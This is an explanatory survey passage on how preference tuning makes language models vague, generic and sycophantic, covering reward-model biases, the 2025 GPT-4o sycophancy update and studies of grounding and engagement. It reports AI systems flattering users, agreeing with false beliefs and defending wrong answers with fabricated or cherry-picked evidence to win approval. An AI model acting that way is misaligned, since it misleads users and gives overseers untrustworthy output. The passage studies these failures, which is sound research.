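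Whether sharpening makes replies more generic depends on which reply was most likely to begin with. Suppose that, before preference tuning, a model answers the baker with "there are many factors to consider" 40% of the time and with each of two specific suggestions 30% of the time. An exponent of 3 raises the generic reply to 54%. If the generic reply instead starts at 30% and one of the suggestions at 40%, the same exponent lowers the generic reply to 23%. A stock phrase may often start as the most likely reply, because its probability is concentrated in a few wordings while specific advice can take many forms.

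The mutual-information score that Li and colleagues used helps to separate the two properties. A reply's log-probability after a message equals that score (with λ = 1) plus the reply's log-probability when the message is unknown:

log p(T | S) = [log p(T | S) − log p(T)] + log p(T).

The part in brackets measures how specific the reply is, and log p(T) measures how common it is in general. Typicality bias rewards both equally. If a compliment and a question about Tuesday are equally likely after the baker's message, they get the same bonus, even though only the compliment would also suit the nurse.

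Raters might also separately prefer text that is common everywhere, which would reward generic replies directly. The HelpSteer test can't detect this because it used a single figure for typicality. Researchers could split that figure into its two parts and test which one predicts the ratings.

### Amplified majorities and inherited preferences

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can collapse to a single reply even if raters don't prefer familiar text. It starts from a case where 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% prefer another. A perfect reward model would score the first reply slightly higher, and a model trained to maximise that score with no penalty would always give the first reply.

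Adding the KL penalty avoids that outcome but brings in the reference model's biases. Suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion, and 60% of raters prefer tea to coffee, but the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. At β = 1, the odds for coffee are 9 × (40/60) = 6 to 1, so the trained model suggests coffee 86% of the time. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, and the model suggests tea 86% of the time. Some value in between would match the raters' 60%, but the same value would not match raters' preferences on most other questions.

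Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a minority preference almost disappears. When they drew two replies to a prompt from a reference model, the model usually made one overwhelmingly more likely than the other. The reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that reply length is partly responsible, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. If each extra token has a probability of 50%, ten of them make a reply about a thousand times less likely.

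However, the experiment compares two exact texts, and a model can express the same opinion in many ways. Any one long reply in favour of tea may be very improbable even if replies in favour of tea are common overall. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model drops minority opinions as often as it drops particular wordings.

To match the raters' proportions, Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety and doesn't use a reference model. One of their two models then produced mostly meaningless text, and they had to restore a KL-style penalty for improbable replies. This suggests that the reference model helps keep the text readable, even though it also passes on its biases.

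GX-Chen and colleagues also blame the objective, for two reasons. The first is the exponential effect of small reward gaps. The second is that when replies have equal rewards, as correct answers to a maths problem usually do, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one correct method was a hundred times more likely than another before training, it should still be a hundred times more likely afterwards.

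Their remedy adds a bonus for good replies that are unlikely under the reference model. This amounts to setting α to −β in the typicality formula. The exponent becomes zero, so each of the three coffee jokes would appear a third of the time.

A competing explanation is that RLHF uses reverse KL divergence, which penalises a model mainly for writing things that its target makes unlikely. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) treats this as the cause because a model can satisfy the penalty by concentrating on one good kind of answer. Forward KL divergence would penalise it for leaving good answers out. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this difference matters only when the model isn't flexible enough to match the target. Otherwise, they argue, both kinds produce the same result, and the problem is the target's shape. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise links collapse under reverse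 KL to cases where the model can't match its target. Nobody has shown how closely a large assistant can match its target across all the messages people send.

### Updates that favour common answers

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) examines how training proceeds. When a model learns from its own attempts, an answer it gives often receives more updates than an equally good answer it gives rarely. An earlier blog post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributed mode collapse to the update rule.

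Sinha and colleagues study a simplified case with a fixed list of possible answers and no penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i and aᵢ is its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward), then during training

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Suppose answers A and B are both correct and earn 1 point, while C is wrong and earns nothing. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The update signal is the probability times the advantage, which is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. A's lead in probability therefore grows, which strengthens its next update relative to B's. This happens only when some answers are worse than others, since every advantage would be zero if all three earned the same reward.

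The correction divides each answer's reward by its probability, so common answers no longer receive extra reinforcement. In the simplified case, each answer's probability settles in proportion to its reward, so A and B each end up with a probability of one half. In practice, the algorithm samples a group of attempts and uses each answer's frequency in the group as its probability. If six of eight attempts give A and two give B, each A receives 1/0.75 = 1.33 points and each B receives 1/0.25 = 4. A minimum frequency prevents very rare answers from receiving enormous rewards.

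Sinha and colleagues tested the correction on puzzles with many valid solutions, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against the others in its group. The table shows the share of valid solutions found by repeatedly sampling from the trained language model.

| Puzzle | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse-probability correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
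| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, and the ordinary version already had a KL penalty. But recovery on the cause-and-effect puzzles ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the group size and minimum frequency.

The correction would be harder to use for conversation. A program can tell when two puzzle solutions are the same, but sixteen replies to the baker would probably all be worded differently. Each would then have a frequency of one in sixteen, so the correction would multiply every reward by the same amount. A developer would first need a reliable way to group replies by meaning. Sinha and colleagues also note that the correction doesn't directly apply to methods that train a separate network to predict rewards, such as the standard form of PPO, an algorithm often used for RLHF.

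### What would separate the explanations

A test with exactly equal rewards would distinguish between several of these explanations. Suppose a researcher gives the same reward to three good answers whose reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a lower reward to everything else. If training reaches the KL-regularised optimum, the three answers should keep their 6:3:1 ratio. If frequent answers benefit from extra updates during training, the leading answer's share of the three should rise well above 60%. Typicality bias should have no effect, because no rater is involved.

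Sinha and colleagues tested a similar case on a small grid, where 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards. If all paths were equally likely, 83% of attempts would reach the first goal. After training with GRPO and a bonus for randomness, nearly 100% did. This supports their explanation, but a grid with two goals is far simpler than a language model, and the experiment used no reference model trained on text.

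Results from DPO suggest that their explanation is incomplete. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't sample replies during training, so frequent answers can't attract extra updates in this way. Yet Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO removed over a third of the diversity that Olmo 3's Instruct model still had. Typicality bias and the KL-regularised optimum both apply to DPO and could explain this loss. None of the three explanations accounts for the diversity that the Think model lost during SFT.

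Varying β should also help, since a heavier penalty should keep a model closer to its reference. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and found that the trained side dominated more when the penalty was weaker. This happened even when the base model had leaned the other way, so a clear reward gap can make a model collapse onto an answer that was not the typical one.

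But Kirk and colleagues found the reverse with summaries, where a heavier penalty reduced diversity. The formula for the optimum can't easily explain that unless the reference model was less varied or training stopped far from the optimum. Also, Dierking and colleagues trained their models only to answer multiple-choice questions, which is much simpler than writing a summary.

The most direct test of typicality bias would be to train two assistants with the same prompts and the same β, one on ordinary comparisons and the other on comparisons balanced so that the preferred reply is no more typical than the rejected one. If raters' preference for familiar text is the main cause of lost variety, the second assistant's replies should stay noticeably more varied. If both assistants lose variety equally, the cause is more likely to be small differences in reward or the updates themselves.

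## Why vague and agreeable replies score well

Typicality bias would help any familiar reply win a comparison, but users complain specifically about vague and approving replies. A vague reply mentions many points without being definite about any of them. Ordinary preference data can't easily show whether vagueness or agreement itself wins comparisons, because an agreeable reply may also be longer, clearer or more accurate than its rival. A cleaner test needs pairs of replies that differ in one feature and little else.

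### Pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite its answer to add one feature. For vagueness, the rewrite had to sound comprehensive while giving too little detail on any point.

Rewriting an answer to make it vague can change other things too, so comparing the vague version with the original would be unfair. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the vague version again, making it concrete by going deeper into one point at roughly the same length. The test compared these two rewrites, so both carried any marks that GPT-4o's editing leaves.

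The team used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they took 78 questions that people had written about language-processing research and generated 22 similar ones.

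Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features, but Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions often needed specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was about and must often have been able to tell which version was the vague one.

The same pairs then went to four reward models, all trained on one collection of preference data called Skywork, and to three LLM judges, which are language models that rate or compare other models' replies. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two figures summarise the choices for each feature:

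skew = share of pairs where the model prefers the version with the feature;

miscalibration = share of pairs where the model and the human majority disagree.

A good model's skew should be close to people's, whatever theirs is. But a model and people can have the same skew and still disagree on individual pairs. If people choose the vague version in 50 pairs out of 100 and a model chooses it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair, so miscalibration is 100%. Tossing a coin would give a miscalibration of about 50%, whatever people preferred.

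### What the models preferred

The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. They also disagreed with the majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

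Sycophancy was an exception to this pattern. The reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but the LLM judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. The judges' bias matters because most popular preference datasets now rely on such judges.

People's choices about sycophancy were also close to random. The published agreement rate implies that, among pairs with a majority choice, all three crowdworkers agreed on only about 22%, while three coin tosses would match 25% of the time. GPT-4o had instructions not to make the agreeable versions over the top, so perhaps the difference was too slight to matter to people. The judges' strong preference is still striking, but the reward models' miscalibration of 40.6% is hard to interpret when the human majority may be mostly chance. People judged vagueness much more consistently,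 with all three agreeing on about 57% of the pairs.

The vagueness result is limited evidence about everyday advice, because Bharadwaj and colleagues used scientific questions. These were chosen because such questions need detailed answers, which makes a preference for the vague answer a clear mistake. The baker who is thinking of closing on Mondays has given very few facts, so a broad answer might be more defensible.

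Their published example also suggests that the pairs differed in more than vagueness. The question is how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The concrete answer discusses particular language models and how they can learn from ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer covers eight topics under headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", and most of them would fit any other research field with a few nouns changed. That makes the answer nearly generic, but it is also a list, and the reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time in the separate test of formatting. If many of the vague versions were lists, some of the apparent preference for vagueness was a preference for lists.

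In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data, people leaned towards the concrete answers, much as they did in the test. The data therefore don't seem to have rewarded vagueness directly. But when only one of the two replies was a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time.

### Repairing the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases through further training. They took Skywork pairs in which neither reply had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing reply. They used these altered pairs to train the reward models to score a vague or flattering reply below the original winner. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

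| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

The repair clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, and it barely changed scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though the interval is wide enough that there may have been no real change. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the reward models already chose agreeable replies less often than people did.

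They didn't train an assistant with the repaired reward models, so we don't know whether its replies would become more concrete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards others. A model that can no longer gain reward by being vague might become more flattering instead.

### How preference tuning amplifies agreement

Earlier evidence that raters reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the chance that raters would prefer a reply. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points.

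Newer evidence also shows a weak preference for agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often the winning reply was the more agreeable one and how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For mistaken moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the preference depends heavily on who is judging and what they are asked to do.

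A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on the assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain this with the KL-regularised optimum, which multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Take a message that contains a mistaken belief, and let p be the reference model's chance of agreeing with it. If m₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing replies and m₀ is the average for correcting ones, then

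odds of agreeing after training = [p / (1 − p)] × (m₁ / m₀).

Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing reply scores 0.1 points more than every correction. At β = 1, agreement rises only to about 22%. At β = 0.05, the odds of agreement are multiplied by 7.4, and agreement rises to 65%. The increase is much smaller if the reference model already gives the right answer almost every time. If it agreed only once in a thousand attempts, the same reward gap at β = 0.05 would raise agreement to just 0.7%.

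When the penalty is heavy, training favors the group of replies with the higher average reward, but when it is light, a few exceptional replies can matter more. Suppose all the agreeing replies score 1, while 90% of the corrections score 0 and the other 10% are superb and score 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so under a heavy penalty (β = 10) training makes it slightly more common. Under a light penalty (β = 1), training makes agreement rarer because the superb corrections score so highly.

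If the reward model fits the raters perfectly, the average reward gap between an agreeing reply and a correcting one equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because the absurd replies lose so heavily.

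Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They generated 128 replies to each question, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to correct the user. Three public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions and scored the correcting replies higher on the rest.

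They then sampled several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more replies, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the others. This is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of the change, but weaker evidence that agreement itself earned the reward. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models might have given higher scores to an encouraging or confident tone.

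In 2023, Sharma and colleagues also found that optimisation had mixed effects. Reinforcement learning for Claude 2 made some kinds of sycophancy more common, but choosing the highest-scoring of several replies from another model reduced two kinds. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

LLM judges can also reward agreement when their instructions describe a pleasant manner. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony still rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps with 20 such values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured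 the opposite values. After ten steps, the gap had been only 0.3 points. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

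The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

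The evidence that users can reward a model like this is stronger than the evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't describe a version trained with the other changes but without the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory, which OpenAI had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases. In later tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a short user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points, with no further training.

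The episode fits a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues haven't tested. They suspect that sycophancy grows faster when users rate replies to their own messages, because a user who is mistaken will often mark a correction down. Thumbs ratings come from these users, whereas crowdworkers usually judge replies to other people's messages.

### Whether vague replies win because they are hard to fault

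If the reply compliments the baker and says there are "many factors to consider", nothing that happens on Mondays can prove it wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may lose fewer comparisons because they are harder to prove wrong, but they did not test this.

Vague replies could win more often even when raters like detail. Suppose a specific reply makes three claims, and each has a 10% chance of containing an error that the rater notices. A rater who notices an error always picks the vague reply, and otherwise picks the specific one 60% of the time. The specific reply has no noticed errors 73% of the time, so it wins only 44% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favour vague replies.

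If this were the main reason, vague replies should do best with raters who are good at spotting errors. In the vagueness test, however, the experts tended to prefer the concrete answers, while the reward models scored the vague ones higher. This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't decisive, because the concrete answers may have contained few errors.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reworded 96 answers to sound more cautious without changing the claims, so that "there is" became "there appears to be". Three LLM judges gave the cautious versions higher scores and flagged one to three fewer answers as containing invented details. However, the edits also added a stock opening and a sentence of filler,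 either of which could have raised the scores.

The same study looked at pairs of answers about images that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had rated. In pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "possibly" and "appears to be", as the rejected ones. Hedges appeared in 60.6% of preferred answers and 55.5% of rejected ones, so most of the excess came from answers that hedged repeatedly. After DPO on such pairs, one model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before.

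Some of those hedges may have been justified, since a model that can't see an image clearly should hedge. A hedged reply can also be specific rather than vague. "No one appears to be sitting on the bench" describes one picture and would be useless for most others. The result suggests that LLM judges reward cautious wording, which may be harder to fault, but it doesn't show that they reward replies that would fit any message.

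Other research suggests that vagueness can instead lower a reply's score. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a "specificity bias", in which LLM judges favor detailed information even when more general information would be more relevant. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests whether reward models overrate assertive and concrete replies, as well as sycophantic ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

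The kind of question may explain part of the conflict. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes that grading with no credit for abstaining rewards guessing. On a maths problem with one correct answer, a confident guess might earn full marks, while a vague reply earns nothing. The baker's question has no answer key, so a rater can't mark "it depends on your goals" as wrong. Vagueness may score well mainly on questions like the baker's. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it on research questions, and none of these studies measured it on advice.

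### Agreement that is specific and false

A plainly false reply can't win by being hard to fault. In one example from Shapira and colleagues, a user suggests that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the sycophantic reply agrees that the body converts one tissue into the other. That is a definite claim that anyone can check. A reward model that scores this reply above a correction must be rewarding the agreement or the way the reply is written.

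Sharma and colleagues found that convincing detail can help a reply that agrees with a misconception outscore a correction. They tested 266 misconceptions with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Persuasive replies that supported the misconception scored higher than bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic replies still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually strong because the team had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that RLHF can teach models to defend wrong answers with fabricated or cherry-picked evidence, which increases approval but hardly changes how often the models are right.

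No experiment here varied vagueness and agreement together. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery on opinions and vagueness on research questions, so their results don't show how a reply that is both vague and agreeable would score. The two kinds of agreement also need different fixes.

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing false agreement by subtracting β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of any reply that endorses a user's mistaken belief. In the example where agreement rose from 20% to 65%, the penalty is 0.1 points and keeps agreement at 20%. This remedy depends on a program that recognises agreement, and they warn that such a program would have trouble telling neutrality from a soft endorsement. It would probably catch the claim about muscle and fat, but it could easily miss a reply that praises the baker's "careful approach" without taking a position on Mondays.

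## Whether assistants engage with what they are given

A compliment on the baker's "careful approach" seems to ignore the Monday takings, but the text alone can't show whether the model used them. Engagement therefore has a narrower meaning here that a reader can check. An assistant engages with a message to the extent that its reply depends on the message, takes up a particular point in it, and checks understanding where the message is unclear.

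A reply can show some of these signs without the others. An assistant that replies "Absolutely, close on Mondays!" takes up the baker's comparison with Saturday but doesn't check whether Monday covers its costs. "Can you tell me more?" is a check of sorts, but it would suit almost any message. Checking helps only when something is missing. If someone asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, asking what they mean wastes their time.

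### Asking before answering

In linguistics, common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share. People build it through grounding acts, which check or show understanding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared how often people and language models use three of these acts in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. A clarification request is meant to prevent a misunderstanding of something already said, a follow-up question asks for more about what was said, and an acknowledgement such as "I understand" shows that the listener has understood.

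The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. For each message the supporter, teacher or fundraiser had written, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point, with an instruction such as "Roleplay a therapist", and had it write its own version. The model and the person were therefore responding to the same text. GPT-4 labelled the grounding acts, and its labels matched the researchers' own well. The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each act.

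| Conversations | Act | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up question | 27.9 | 10.8 |
| | Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| | Clarification request | 3.1 | 0 |
| English lessons | Follow-up question | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| | Acknowledgement | 16.6 | 5.7 |
| | Clarification request | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Requests for donations | Follow-up question | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| | Acknowledgement | 6.1 | 1.8 |
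| | Clarification request | 0.3 | 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, though the nine reductions in their table average about 73%. But GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the English teachers did.

In one lesson, a student wrote about being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 said that this was great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility, a reply that would suit a team captain just as well. In another conversation, someone moving to a new job was sad because friends at work were upset about the move. The human supporter asked, "Are you happy about the new position?" GPT-3.5 offered sympathy and advised that communication is key to healthy relationships.

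The counting method probably exaggerates the gap in acknowledgements. A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, so "I can understand why that would make you feel down" didn't count when advice followed it. People chatting online often send a short "I see" as a whole message, but chat assistants rarely do.

Frequency also says nothing about timing. An assistant that ended every message with a question would have a high count and irritate everyone. To check whether the model used an act at the same points as the person, Shaikh and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa:

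κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of messages on which the model and the person agree, meaning that both use the act or neither does, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For follow-up questions in emotional support, κ was 0.12. At the rates in the table, that corresponds to agreement on about 71% of messages, compared with 67% by chance.

People don't fully agree on when to ask follow-up questions either. When pairs of counsellors independently wrote the next message in 50 of the conversations, their κ for follow-up questions was only 0.36. The model's timing was much worse than theirs, but not every departure from the original supporter was necessarily a mistake.

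### Fewer questions and more acknowledgements

To test whether post-training causes the gap, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model, on example conversations. They then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, the preference data that GPT-4 had rated. They also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human feedback with either DPO or PPO. These are the results for emotional support, again as percentages of messages.

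| Writer | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarification requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral after SFT | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral after SFT and DPO | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama base model | 15.6 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama after SFT | 15.2 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama after SFT and DPO | 11.2 | 16.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama after SFT and PPO | 12.1 | 14.1 | 2.6 |

The Mistral results don't fit the paper's summary that training on preference data reduces grounding acts. DPO lowered Mistral's rate of follow-up questions but raised its rate of acknowledgements by more. Each message has only one label, so the rates for each act can be added, and the share of Mistral's messages with any grounding act rose from 32.6% to 36.0%. Only the fall in follow-up questions is consistent across both models, and the confidence intervals for Mistral overlap.

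The complaint about generic replies has more to do with what replaced the questions than with the total. "I understand" fits most messages, while a good follow-up question usually depends on what the person wrote. The Mistral results are therefore compatible with DPO making replies more generic, although Shaikh and colleagues didn't measure specificity.

Mistral's agreement with people about timing also fell for all three acts. For acknowledgements, κ dropped from 0.27 to 0.19, so the extra acknowledgements often came where the human supporter had done something else. Some decline was likely anyway, because DPO started from the SFT checkpoint with the highest κ, and the highest of ten scores is usually inflated by chance. But an inflated starting score can't easily explain why agreement kept falling as DPO continued, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.89 between training steps and κ.

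Preference tuning is only part of the cause. The Llama base model already asked far fewer follow-up questions than people did, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap that remained after DPO.

The training data suggest one reason for the further fall. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A judge who sees only one reply from each side can tell that a question delays the answer, but can't see the better answer it might lead to. If the assistant asks the baker whether Monday's sales cover that day's wages, the benefit comes in its next reply, after the judge has made the comparison.

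Telling GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts, such as follow-up questions, made it overuse them. When told to ask and acknowledge carefully, like a trained therapist, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for people. The timing of these questions moved closer to people's, with agreement (κ) rising from 0.12 to 0.26. It made few clarification requests, and these matched people's slightly less often than chance would predict.

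### What newer work adds

These experiments tested models from 2023. Developers have since built assistants that ask questions before they start work, so it is no longer fair to say that assistants almost never ask for clarification. Recent studies look instead at what happens after the assistant asks.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether a person and a model could coordinate well enough to solve a puzzle. The Helper sees a pattern of four pieces and describes it in a text chat to the Worker, who has to rebuild it from 24 similar-looking pieces. The relevant pieces stay the same over four puzzles, so two people would normally settle on names for them, use fewer words and make fewer mistakes. Forty people played with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker.

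The pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, as human pairs did in earlier research. But their success rate did not improve significantly from one puzzle to the next, with or without the shared view. Solving puzzles is a stricter test of understanding than counting phrases such as "I understand", because a misunderstood description leads to a wrong pattern. But it can't show which partner was responsible, and with 40 people and four puzzles each, the study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. It also didn't include pairs of people using the same chat window.

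A clarifying question can also make a poor answer more convincing. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or buying earbuds. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering. Each person received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart-lock task, for example, the brief required installation within a week, and the assistant asked whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves. A faulty answer could match that preference but miss the deadline.

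People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking its replies, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted replies unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about than in other parts. The mistakes were already hard to spot, as only six of the 21 people in a pilot noticed a broken requirement.

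Part of the extra satisfaction was probably deserved, because the answers in this group were tailored to people's preferences. Zheng and colleagues tested the clarifying questions and the tailoring together, so either could have made people less careful. But neither justifies accepting an answer that breaks a stated requirement. A clarifying question alone is therefore weak evidence of engagement, because the final answer also has to fit the user's reply and the original request.

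### AI agents commenting on one another's posts

Evidence of disengagement comes from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Shekkizhar and Earle collected about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks in January and February 2026. They found that most agents varied their wording from one comment to the next, but 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post above them.

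Shekkizhar and Earle measured how varied each agent's comments were by compressing pairs of them, both together and separately. If two comments repeat each other, the compressed pair takes up little more space than one compressed comment. Among agents with at least ten comments, 67.5% scored 0.8 or higher on a scale where 0 means that the comments are nearly identical and values near 1 mean that they have little in common. This figure is approximate because compression works poorly on short texts, and the median comment had only 22 tokens. Shekkizhar and Earle rejected the same measure for comparing comments with posts for this reason.

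The 65% comes from a sample of about 50,000 comments and overstates how many were unrelated to the post. In that sample, 56% of comments shared no content word with the post, but embeddings linked 29% of those to it. That leaves about 40% of all the comments with no sign of a connection on either measure.

These comments fail the substitution test, but most don't fail it in the way that users of assistants complain about. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 2,000 comments and labelled 28% as spam, 22.2% as off-topic, 16.7% as self-promotion and only 8.2% as generic affirmations, such as "Great insight! Everyone follow and upvote!" These shares don't describe the whole platform, because Shekkizhar and Earle chose the sample by specificity score rather than at random.

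Nobody outside Moltbook knows which models wrote the comments or what instructions they had. An agent whose owner told it to advertise a project will do so under any post, following its instructions closely while ignoring the post. There was also no comparison with comments by people, who leave plenty of spam and one-word replies on their own social networks.

The agents did better when they replied to a particular comment. 27% of these replies had no content word in common with the comment they answered, compared with 56% of comments placed directly under a post. However, direct replies made up 5% of the total and may have come from more capable agents. The difference is consistent with models responding more specifically when given one message to answer, but it doesn't prove that they do.

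### Feedback on stories

The results look very different when someone asks a model to comment on a piece of writing. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) damaged copies of 326 short stories by deleting a sentence, swapping two neighbouring sentences, or translating the story into German and back ten times. Eight models commented on the damaged and original versions, and three people judged each of 1,920 pieces of feedback.

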